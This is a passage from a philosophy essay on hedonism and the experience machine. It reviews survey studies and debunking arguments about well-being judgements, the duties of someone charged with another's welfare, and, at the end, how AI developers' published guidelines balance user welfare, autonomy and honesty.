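The ideas were less clearly separated in a much larger survey. In *Evaluating others' well-being*, Saito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn 1,200 Wikipedia articles about Japanese entertainers into biographies of fictional ones. They asked 6,000 people in Japan to read six biographies each and rate how far each celebrity was living a good life, a happy life and a meaningful life. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, the ratings for good and happy lives correlated at 0.83, and those for good and meaningful lives at 0.69.

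These correlations are compatible with Kneer and Haybron's results, because people can distinguish two things that usually occur together. In most biographies, a career that goes well brings both happiness and admiration, so people who distinguish a good life from a happy one will still give the two similar scores. Kneer and Haybron, by contrast, deliberately chose men who were happy and bad. Saito and colleagues also asked the three questions consecutively and always in the same order, which may have made the answers more alike. Their survey still found some differences. For instance, artistic and cultural contributions raised ratings of a meaningful life the most, while personal hardship lowered ratings of a happy life the most.

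### Richard the painter

Bronsteen and colleagues wanted to compare hedonism with both of its main rivals. In their first experiment, 1,253 people each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The researchers varied how happy he was, how successful he was, or how much he had wanted his career, and tried to hold the other two steady. They doubted that most people would understand a question about "welfare", so they asked, "How well did Richard's life go for him?" The average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

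| What varied between stories | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy he was | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| How successful he was | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| How much he had wanted this career | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three things made a difference, so participants as a group don't seem to have accepted hedonism, a simple desire theory, or a theory on which only success counts. The successful Richard scored 1.3 points higher than the unsuccessful one, even though both were very happy. A hedonist could say that participants imagined the successful Richard, a famous painter, as the happier of the two. Bronsteen and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating several times how happy Richard was and adding that he didn't care about recognition.

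Unhappiness had by far the largest effect. A sad Richard scored almost two points lower than one who was neither happy nor sad. But going from neutral to high raised the score by 0.9 for happiness, 0.8 for success and 1.0 for wanting the career, so happiness had no special advantage there. This comparison is closer to the choice Nozick's readers face, because his machine takes an ordinary life and makes it blissful. However, scores close to 7 had little room to rise, which could hide a difference.

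The bottom row is awkward for a desire theorist. In the painter's story, "low" meant that Richard had never wanted to paint and had hoped to be a professional athlete, and "neutral" meant that he had no real desire to do anything in particular. A desire theorist would expect Richard to be worse off in the "low" version, where his hope was thwarted, but the average scores for the two versions were practically the same.

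In the second experiment, 1,128 people read about someone who was well off according to one theory and badly off according to another. Jenny, for instance, teaches ballet in a small town and is happy, but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another version, she has become that ballerina and still wants to be one, but is miserable. Happy characters received average well-being ratings of 5.57 when they lacked what they wanted and 5.02 when they had achieved little. Unhappy characters averaged 3.89 when they were successful and 3.71 when they had what they wanted.

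Bronsteen and colleagues call this hedonic dominance, but admit they can't be sure the happy Jenny is as happy as the successful Jenny is successful. The descriptions are uneven. The unhappy ballerina wakes up feeling bad, often frowns, and spends most of her time sad, angry or irritable, while only two short sentences are about her having what she wants, so anybody would think mainly about her mood.

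Bronsteen and colleagues put more trust in a statistical analysis of participants' ratings of how happy, successful and satisfied each character was. When the stories set happiness against success, the happiness rating best predicted how well participants said the character's life was going, with a standardised coefficient of 0.57, compared with 0.41 for getting what she wanted and 0.20 for success. The researchers think it unlikely that people treated "Was Jenny happy?" and "How well is Jenny's life going for her?" as the same question, but concede that they can't rule it out.

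Neither experiment tests the experience requirement, since Richard presumably knows whether he is famous and Jenny knows that she isn't in Paris. But the experiments do help explain why half of Weijers's students chose the machine for Boris. People who think happiness is the largest part of well-being, but not all of it, might well give up reality for much more happiness.

### How much can a majority show?

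Philosophers seem to disagree with this ranking. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 13 per cent accepted hedonism, 19 per cent a desire theory and 53 per cent an objective list theory. In the same survey, 77 per cent said they would not enter Nozick's machine. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because someone who gives happiness the most weight but also gives some to success has to reject hedonism, and her view is then much like an objective list theory with happiness at the top.

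Asking people outright whether hedonism is true would be no use. Weijers says in a note that he has often asked non-philosophers whether an event can make their lives go better or worse if they never experience its effects, directly or indirectly. They answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he then asks whether an insult behind their backs makes their lives go worse for them if they never experience any of its effects. A question about a particular person, such as Boris, at least gives people something definite to judge.

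Some defenders of hedonism say that people object to the machine because they aren't thinking only about well-being. Surveys can test this psychological claim, which predicts that people who consider only Boris's own good will favour neither of two equally happy lives. Most of Rowland's participants favoured one. Either they were judging his well-being and aren't hedonists, or their other values influenced their answers despite the words "for himself".

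Kneer and Haybron's results make the second explanation less likely for morality, since most people said that a slave owner was doing just as well as a good doctor. We don't yet know whether people can also set aside beauty, excellence and meaning. One could find out by asking people which twin, Molly or Polly, is doing better, and then which has the better life. If most people saw a difference only in answer to the second question, the hedonist's explanation would look much stronger.

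No survey result could prove that contact with reality is good for anyone. For centuries people knew what health was but wrongly believed that bloodletting improved it. Doctors corrected that mistake by counting which patients recovered. Nobody can check a theory of well-being this way, because counting the lives that went well requires knowing what makes a life go well. Bronsteen and colleagues ask where else moral theory could start than with what people believe about how to live.

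Hedonists rely on intuitions too, such as those about Kawall's soldier and Silverstein's smokers, so they can't dismiss what nine in ten people say about Boris just because it is an intuition. They need a reason to think it is less trustworthy than the intuitions they use themselves.

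## Are our judgements about well-being in the machine reliable?

There are serious reasons to doubt these judgements, but most of them are also reasons to doubt that pleasure is good for people, a claim hedonists can't give up. Even if people do judge the machine bad for the person inside it, and aren't confusing her good with morality or beauty, they could be wrong. People who have learned that deception usually hurts may go on thinking it bad for someone it can never hurt. They would then make the same judgement whether or not it was true, so their judgement would be no evidence against hedonism.

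### How people come to want reality

Silverstein explains the judgement by the way our desires form. He builds on Richard Brandt's theory that we come to want things by associating them with pleasure, and on a similar account by Peter Railton, who isn't a hedonist but thinks hedonists can argue strongly along these lines. The explanation has five steps:

1. When acting on a desire brings happiness, the desire gets stronger. When it brings unhappiness, the desire gets weaker.
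2. We therefore come to want some things for their own sake that we first wanted because they made us happy.
3. Being deceived nearly always ends in suffering, so one of the things we come to want for its own sake is contact with reality.
4. Our judgements about what is good for people tend to follow our desires.
5. So we judge that the machine is bad for people, even though losing touch with reality causes no suffering there.

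A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it and come to want to do it for its own sake. Silverstein thinks she would then carry on even if it stopped making her happy, though repeated misery would eventually put her off. Brandt held that all our desires begin this way. Silverstein finds that claim controversial and says he needs only the weaker claim that many do.

Silverstein thinks experience strengthens our desires for things like friendship and autonomy but weakens the desire to pursue happiness directly. His reason is what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim too single-mindedly at pleasure tend to miss it. Someone who makes friends only for enjoyment, for example, will probably not enjoy them much. Desires shaped in this way prepare us badly for the machine, where thinking only of your own happiness would get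 it for you.

On this account, people who recoil from the machine have healthy intuitions. Silverstein agrees with the philosopher R. M. Hare that our intuitions are suited to ordinary cases and are a poor guide to very unusual ones. But some of the critics' cases are less unusual. Kagan's businessman is deceived without any machine, and some real affairs stay secret until everyone involved has died.

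The third step is also less simple than it looks, because the pain of being deceived usually comes when the deception is discovered. A woman who reads her husband's messages and learns of an affair was happy until she looked. If she learned only by association, she might learn to stop looking. And the news hurts so much because she already wanted him to be faithful, so the pain can't be the source of that desire. Silverstein could plausibly answer that the desire grew out of plainer deceptions in her childhood, such as a playground swap that cheated her out of her lunch, but this would be a guess.

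Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, defends a modern version of the psychology. He proposes that when we want something for its own sake, the desire lasts only because we associate it with pleasure. Just imagining that we have what we want may provide that pleasure, which is how he explains a monk's lifelong desire for sex. This makes the theory easier to believe but less useful to Silverstein, because a desire sustained by imagination needn't lead to anything that makes us happy.

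Garson also explains what could prove him wrong. Some researchers believe that dopamine signals cause both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, in which case the pleasure isn't what strengthens them. He considers the evidence inconclusive. Some Parkinson's patients compulsively want more of their medication without greatly enjoying it, rather like Silverstein's imaginary smokers. Garson thinks this is also compatible with his theory.

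### Crisp's hunters

Crisp's explanation, in *Reasons and the Good* (2006), starts with Stone Age hunters. Those who brought home more food would have received a larger share of it, along with esteem and status. Those who valued accomplishment for its own sake would probably have hunted better, and so gained more of these rewards. Valuing honesty and genuineness would have helped people avoid deception and understand the world. We may find the machine bad for people partly because we are descended from those who thrived by caring about such things. Crisp wonders whether our respect for accomplishment is "a kind of collective bad faith", but concedes that his explanation can't discredit that respect without further argument.

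Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, asks why an evolutionary origin should undermine these beliefs when it doesn't undermine our beliefs about mathematics. A fairly good answer is that counting lions correctly helped our ancestors because there really were that many lions, whereas prizing accomplishment would have brought a hunter more meat whether or not accomplishment was good for him in itself. We can therefore explain why he prized it without supposing that he was right.

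### From wanting to judging

Bramble raises three challenges to Silverstein and Crisp. He first asks how wanting or valuing something leads to a feeling that it is good for people in general. A woman who loves sailing doesn't usually conclude that it would be good for a friend who hates boats. Silverstein can't treat this step as automatic, since he insists that caring about something is different from its being good for us.

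A hedonist might reply that the sailor has met people who dislike sailing, while hardly anyone meets a person who is happy to be deceived. Or she could explain the judgement without appealing to desire. Most of us have watched other people suffer when they discovered they had been deceived, and we may have learned directly from this that deception is bad for people. That would explain why we apply the judgement to strangers.

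Bramble also asks which judgements can't be explained away like this, since any theory of well-being has to rely on some. Even the verdict on Silverstein's joyless smokers may be explained away, since readers may reach it only because they want to be happy and don't share the smokers' craving.

The third challenge is that some people may share the judgement without having the desire, as Bramble suspects he does. He also doubts that he values authenticity and accomplishment in the way Crisp describes. He may have picked up the judgement from people who do, as children pick up their parents' views about food they have never tasted. He may also be wrong about what he wants. One philosopher's report about himself is weak evidence, but a survey could ask people how much they care about contact with reality and, separately, whether the machine is bad for a stranger. If those who don't care say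 it is bad just as often as those who do, that would be evidence against Silverstein's fourth step.

### Does the story about desire support hedonism?

Silverstein thinks his account of how our desires form explains away a judgement that is awkward for hedonism and also provides evidence that hedonism is true. If happiness gives rise to all our desires, he argues, that would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good for us in itself.

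Lin replies that the psychological story, even if true, doesn't support hedonism. If we learned that our desires get stronger when they help us spread our genes, we wouldn't conclude that spreading our genes is the only thing good for us. Pleasure might likewise train our desires without being what makes our lives go well. Lin adds that hedonism doesn't remove the coincidence. Even if pleasure is the only good, it is remarkable that our desires develop in line with it, unless a benevolent deity arranged this.

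Lin also thinks the argument discredits far more than Silverstein intends. It assumes that our judgements about value reflect what we want for its own sake, and that our coming to want something gives us no reason to expect it to be good for us. Both assumptions apply to the judgement that pleasure is good, so if the argument works, we can't trust that judgement either. Lin compares this with the philosopher Sharon Street's 2006 argument that evolution's influence on our values threatens the idea that value is independent of our attitudes. Street didn't conclude that one of those values, reproduction, has a stronger claim than the rest.

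Lin allows that Silverstein may be addressing only critics who treat our desires as a close guide to what is good for us. Those critics may have to accept that desires shaped by happiness point towards happiness. But Lin's argument starts from a judgement that one of two lives is better for the person, so it doesn't depend on a link between our desires and what is good for us.

### Is the belief that pleasure is good any safer?

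Fletcher raises a similar objection against Crisp. Early humans who took pleasure in eating, having sex and finding out about their surroundings would have done better than those who didn't. Fletcher thinks that valuing pleasure would also have helped them. Evolution would then explain our belief that pleasure is good just as well as it explains our respect for accomplishment.

His point about valuing pleasure is less secure. A fox can eat because it enjoys eating, without any view about whether enjoyment is good. A hedonist could therefore say that natural selection gave us pleasure, but that we believe it is good because we know what it feels like. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, argues that introspection is a reliable way to learn about our experience. He thinks we learn that pleasure is good in the same way we learn that sounds have volume. He is defending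 hedonism about moral value, but a hedonist about well-being could borrow the argument. The essay *Against meta-ethical hedonism* opposes this strategy, which it describes as claiming special access to the value of pleasure, free from the doubts that affect our beliefs about other values.

That access may be less special than it seems. Katz (2008) considers whether pleasure only appears valuable because we project our desires onto it. He suggests that this may be true of some good feelings but is not true of all of them. A person with toothache will find it hard to believe that she is only projecting. She can tell that the pain feels dreadful and that she wants it to stop, but it is harder to say whether she observes or infers that it is bad for her.

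Even if a hedonist can observe through introspection that pain is bad, introspection can't show her that nothing else is good or bad for her in itself. It wouldn't reveal whether her husband's fidelity is good for her, because his fidelity isn't one of her experiences. She still needs another argument against the value of fidelity. If she uses Silverstein's or Crisp's, she must also hold that introspection independently supports her belief about pleasure and that beliefs about love or achievement have no comparable support. Combining introspection with one of these arguments is probably her best option, but it relies on a disputed claim about what introspection can show.

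### The unreliable friend

Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, offers an explanation of the judgement against the machine that does not discredit all our other judgements. In his example, your old friend Ann has let you down so often that you have learned never to rely on her. One day you need her to take you to hospital, and you know for certain that she will come. You would still feel uncomfortable saying that you can count on her, because the rule you learned still influences you.

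Fanciullo thinks we judge well-being by similar rules. Our judgements track what has reliably led to enjoyment or suffering, and we think badly of a deceived life because deception usually means that pain will follow. In Lin's comparison, both lives are over and contain the same experiences, so no pain can follow, but we still feel uneasy about the life in the machine.

Fanciullo applies this to Stevenson's case of Peter, who is cheerful although a relative has died, his relationship has ended and his employer has demoted him. Stevenson says Peter is doing well but his life isn't going well. Fanciullo replies that we simply expect Peter to have some painful times ahead. He thinks philosophers have repeatedly mistaken signs of future enjoyment, such as knowledge and achievement, for things that are good for us in themselves. The mistake ordinarily does little harm, because the signs are reliable.

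Fanciullo answers Lin's point about coincidence by proposing that to enjoy something just is to take yourself to be getting what you are genuinely attracted to. On this view, we should expect desires that lead to enjoyment to grow stronger. If enjoyment is also the only thing that is good for us in itself, we should equally expect our desires to lead us towards our good.

But that last condition is hedonism itself. An objective list theorist could say that our desires lead us towards friendship and knowledge, and that we enjoy these because they are good for us. Fanciullo agrees that how our desires form does not by itself favour hedonism. He gives hedonists a consistent way to dismiss the judgement about the machine while keeping their other judgements, but people who aren't already hedonists have no obvious reason to adopt it.

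His proposal does explain why a false belief about a marriage seems bad for us when the stargazer's false belief doesn't. Mistakes about marriages often lead to suffering, and mistakes about distant stars never do. But a desire theorist can also explain the difference by saying that people care more about their marriages than about distant stars.

Bramble's example of Van Gogh is harder for Fanciullo to explain. Living artists generally enjoy being famous, so fame is a fairly reliable sign of enjoyment to come. If we can't help applying such rules to lives that are over, Van Gogh's fame should seem to make his life better for him. Yet Bramble, and probably many of his readers, feel that it did him no good. Knowing that Van Gogh would never enjoy his fame seems to stop us from applying the rule, and Fanciullo needs to explain why knowing that the businessman would never suffer doesn't stop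 us from applying the other one.

He could say that everyone is used to the idea that the dead enjoy nothing, while nobody is used to deceptions that are certain never to be discovered. If so, people who spent years among pleasant illusions that never hurt them should gradually stop thinking that such illusions are bad for anyone.

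## What should someone charged with another person's welfare do?

Someone charged with a competent adult's welfare should not put her in the machine if she refuses, because she has refused, whether or not her refusal shows that the machine would be bad for her. If people refuse for reasons other than their own good, as Silverstein and Kawall suggest, then an agent told only to promote their welfare could have reason to put them in the machine anyway. The need for consent would normally prevent this, but some people can't consent, and others can't be asked without revealing the answer to them.

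### The monument

The best-known example of this gap is in Scanlon (1975). *Preference and urgency* describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He evidently wants the monument more than the food, but Scanlon denies that this gives him as strong a claim to other people's help with the monument as he would have to their help in getting enough to eat.

Scanlon asked how we should compare the effects of a policy on different people. He calls a standard for doing this subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. A subjective standard ranks the monument above food, because the man does. Most of us put food first, so we seem to use an objective standard, but Scanlon finds the reasons for using one inconclusive and possibly circular. They would be circular, for example, if we said that food comes first because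 people need it, and then defined a need as whatever others ought to help people get.

The example is about claims on others, so it doesn't show that the monument would do the man no good. Suppose he would also skip meals to pay for a week in a grand hotel. He wants the week for his own sake and would enjoy it enormously, but strangers still have less reason to help him with the hotel than with food. So his weak claim to others' help with the monument could mean either that it wouldn't benefit him or that it would benefit him in a way that others needn't help provide.

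A trustee has to decide whether giving a person what he wants would benefit him. Suppose she holds £5,000 to spend on the welfare of a man who would go without food to build a monument to his god. If he wants the monument purely for his god's sake, she should buy him food rather than give him cash, which he would spend on marble. If her instructions are instead to spend the money as he would wish, she should order the marble, even though he will go hungry.

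Neither instruction is obviously the right one to give her. If she followed the first, she would be treating the man's faith as an obstacle to feeding him, and if she followed the second, nobody would be looking after him. Darwall holds that a person's welfare is what anyone who cares for that person should want for that person's sake. She can learn from this whose sake to consider, but not whether the monument counts toward the man's welfare.

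### One refusal, three diagnoses

Suppose a healthy adult declines a wholly simulated life, and a friend who has promised to look after her wonders what to do. She may have judged correctly that life inside would be worse for her. She may instead have a moral or aesthetic commitment, such as a promise to keep or a horror of living among illusions, although she would in fact be better off inside. Or she may have considered only her own good and got it wrong, perhaps because she couldn't imagine so much pleasure. Her friend's instructions then have these results:

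| Why she refuses | If he must promote her welfare | If he must serve what she values |
|---|---|---|
| She judges correctly that the machine would be worse for her | Leave her out | Leave her out |
| She has a moral or aesthetic commitment, though she would be better off inside | Plug her in, but her refusal overrides this | Leave her out |
| She is mistaken about her own good and would be better off inside | Plug her in, but her refusal overrides this | Show her the mistake, and plug her in only if she then agrees |

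The last verdict is the least obvious. If she wanted only the life that is best for her, serving what she values also gives him a reason to choose the machine, since she has only misjudged how to get that life. But because she refused, he still has to persuade her first.

The two instructions therefore conflict most sharply when she refuses because of a commitment. The simplest desire theory rules out such a conflict, but anyone who believes in self-sacrifice has to allow for it.

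Why she refuses also affects what he should say to her. If she has underestimated the pleasure, a trial run or a conversation with someone who has tried the machine might change her mind. If she refuses because she promised to bring up her niece, telling her how delightful the machine is would not address her reason, and he would do better to ask whether anyone else could look after the girl.

He can't work out what is good for her just by learning that she acted from a commitment. The table stipulates that she would be better off inside, but a woman who refuses for her niece's sake might be worse off inside as well. Her refusal gives him little evidence either way, so he has to rely on a theory of well-being. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks the machine would raise her well-being by 20 if hedonism is true and lower it by 20 if it is false. If he is 51 per cent confident of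 hedonism, the expected gain from plugging her in is

(0.51 × 20) − (0.49 × 20) = 0.4,

and an instruction to promote her welfare tells him to do it. At 49 per cent, it tells him to leave her out. One good journal article could move him from one figure to the other. That seems a poor way to decide how somebody spends the rest of her life, and it is a reason not to give anyone a bare instruction to promote another person's welfare.

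### Why her refusal overrides the verdict

Putting a competent adult in the experience machine against her will is an assault, even if her experiences there are wonderful. Hedonists can agree, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, not about what we may do to them for their own good. But they can't easily explain the wrong by pointing to harm. The machine erases the woman's memory of the abduction, so she won't resent it, and if someone plugs her in while she sleeps, she won't be frightened either.

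An objective list theorist who thinks that running one's own life is good for a person can say that the woman loses something. Autonomy is then one of the goods her friend should promote, and enough pleasure might outweigh it. Most people who object to the abduction are probably making a stronger claim, that her life is hers to run and he isn't entitled to trade her autonomy for pleasure. If so, autonomy limits how he may promote her welfare, whether or not it is also part of her welfare.

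A man charged with a woman's welfare can respect her refusal to enter the experience machine without having to help with everything she values. If she plans to spend her savings on her brother's gambling debts, he may have no right to stop her, but he can decline to drive her to the bank. People who readily sacrifice themselves may particularly need a friend who looks after their interests when their generosity would harm them, because an adviser who served only what they valued would help them ruin themselves.

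### When nobody can ask

Suppose a woman who always said she would refuse the machine has a severe stroke and is now in distress. Her doctors could give her a happy simulated life, but she can no longer understand the choice, so her guardian has to decide. He has only her earlier refusal to go on, which many people would treat like an advance refusal of medical treatment.

How far that refusal still applies depends on why she refused. If she had a young daughter to bring up, and the daughter is now forty, that reason is gone. If she couldn't bear the thought of living among illusions, that reason still holds, and a guardian who serves what she valued should keep her out of the machine. If she was wrong about what would be good for her, the guardian has more reason to set the refusal aside, though he should be very sure of his own view before he does.

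In Kagan's example of the deceived businessman, a friend who has learned of the wife's affair can't ask him whether he would want to know about it, because asking would reveal it. If the businessman would otherwise never find out, a hedonist who cares only about the businessman's welfare should keep quiet. A friend who goes by what the businessman values should probably tell him, if he hates being deceived. Whether the friend tells him or keeps quiet, the friend has to decide without his consent.

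### AI assistants

AI assistants regularly make smaller choices that nobody has consented to in detail, such as whether to mention a problem the user didn't ask about. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines these assistants as artificial agents that plan and carry out actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. It discusses well-being in a separate chapter from value alignment, which makes sense because an assistant could do everything a user expects and still leave them lonelier or unable to manage without it. Gabriel and colleagues think relationships with assistants should be beneficial, preserve autonomy, and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

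Engineers have often treated what people choose as what is good for them. Lehman (2023) points out in *Machine Love* that most recommendation systems are built on the assumption that a person's choices reveal what he truly wants. On this assumption, a man who scrolls through social media for four hours truly wanted to do so, and irrational behaviour such as addiction is impossible by definition.

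Lehman built a simple simulation to show what this leaves out. A simulated person wanders around a grid looking for squares that meet his needs, from shelter to realising his potential. The squares differ in how strongly they attract him and how quickly they satisfy a need. In the supportive version, the most attractive squares also satisfy him fastest. In the adversarial version, Lehman adds very attractive squares that satisfy the need for belonging only slowly. The simulated person stays on a square until it has met his need or a more basic one becomes pressing, so he can spend longer on the slow squares. A company that measured only time spent would conclude that those squares were the best for him. Lehman designed the grid to produce this problem, so the simulation illustrates how it can happen but not how often it happens with real products.

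An assistant that inferred people's welfare from their choices could be wrong about both the man who scrolls all evening, though it does him little good, and a woman who refuses a machine that might do her a great deal of good. Lehman would prefer machines to help people pursue their own growth while respecting their autonomy. But growth may not be the same as welfare either. In Haybron's example, a diplomat named Angela chooses the more excellent life over the one that would be better for her.

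Current documents from two leading AI developers address both welfare and choice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It lists a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated preferences, autonomy and well-being as separate things for Claude to pay attention to. Its example for autonomy is a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. For well-being, Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

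Askell and colleagues say that people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. This test depends more on what a person values than on her welfare. A campaigner might, on reflection, endorse an assistant that helps her work eighty hours a week for her cause, even though she knows it is wearing her out.

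Anthropic directs Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life, rather than impose its own notion of what is good for each person. By that standard, flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation are corrosive, moralising is disrespectful, and honesty and encouraging genuine connection are real care. A hedonist could accept all of this as practical advice, since flattered and isolated people tend to end up unhappy.

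OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation and describes it as helping people pursue "what matters to them".

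Silverstein found two meanings in "matters", and here the word most naturally means what people care about. None of the five values is called well-being, but care comes closest. According to Newsroom America's summary, a model shows care by considering the situation of anyone its work affects, following relevant social and professional norms, and working dependably. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The emphasis on choice isn't new, since OpenAI (2025) already aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible.

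The new Spec also covers people who may be making a mistake. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism or worse. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out what she may have overlooked and help her reconsider, but it shouldn't act on its prediction of her eventual decision as though she had already made it. Under the same rule, the friend in the table would explain to the woman why she may be wrong about her own good, then leave the decision to her.

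OpenAI and Anthropic are both describing their aims. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals.

An assistant committed to honesty can sometimes settle what to do without deciding what is good for the user. Suppose an old man with a few weeks to live asks an assistant whether his memoir is any good. It is dull, and nobody else will read it. If his well-being depends only on his experience, and false praise would make him happier, an assistant told only to promote his welfare should praise the book. An assistant that followed either company's document wouldn't, whether or not the lie would be bad for him. It could still truthfully tell him which chapter is best.
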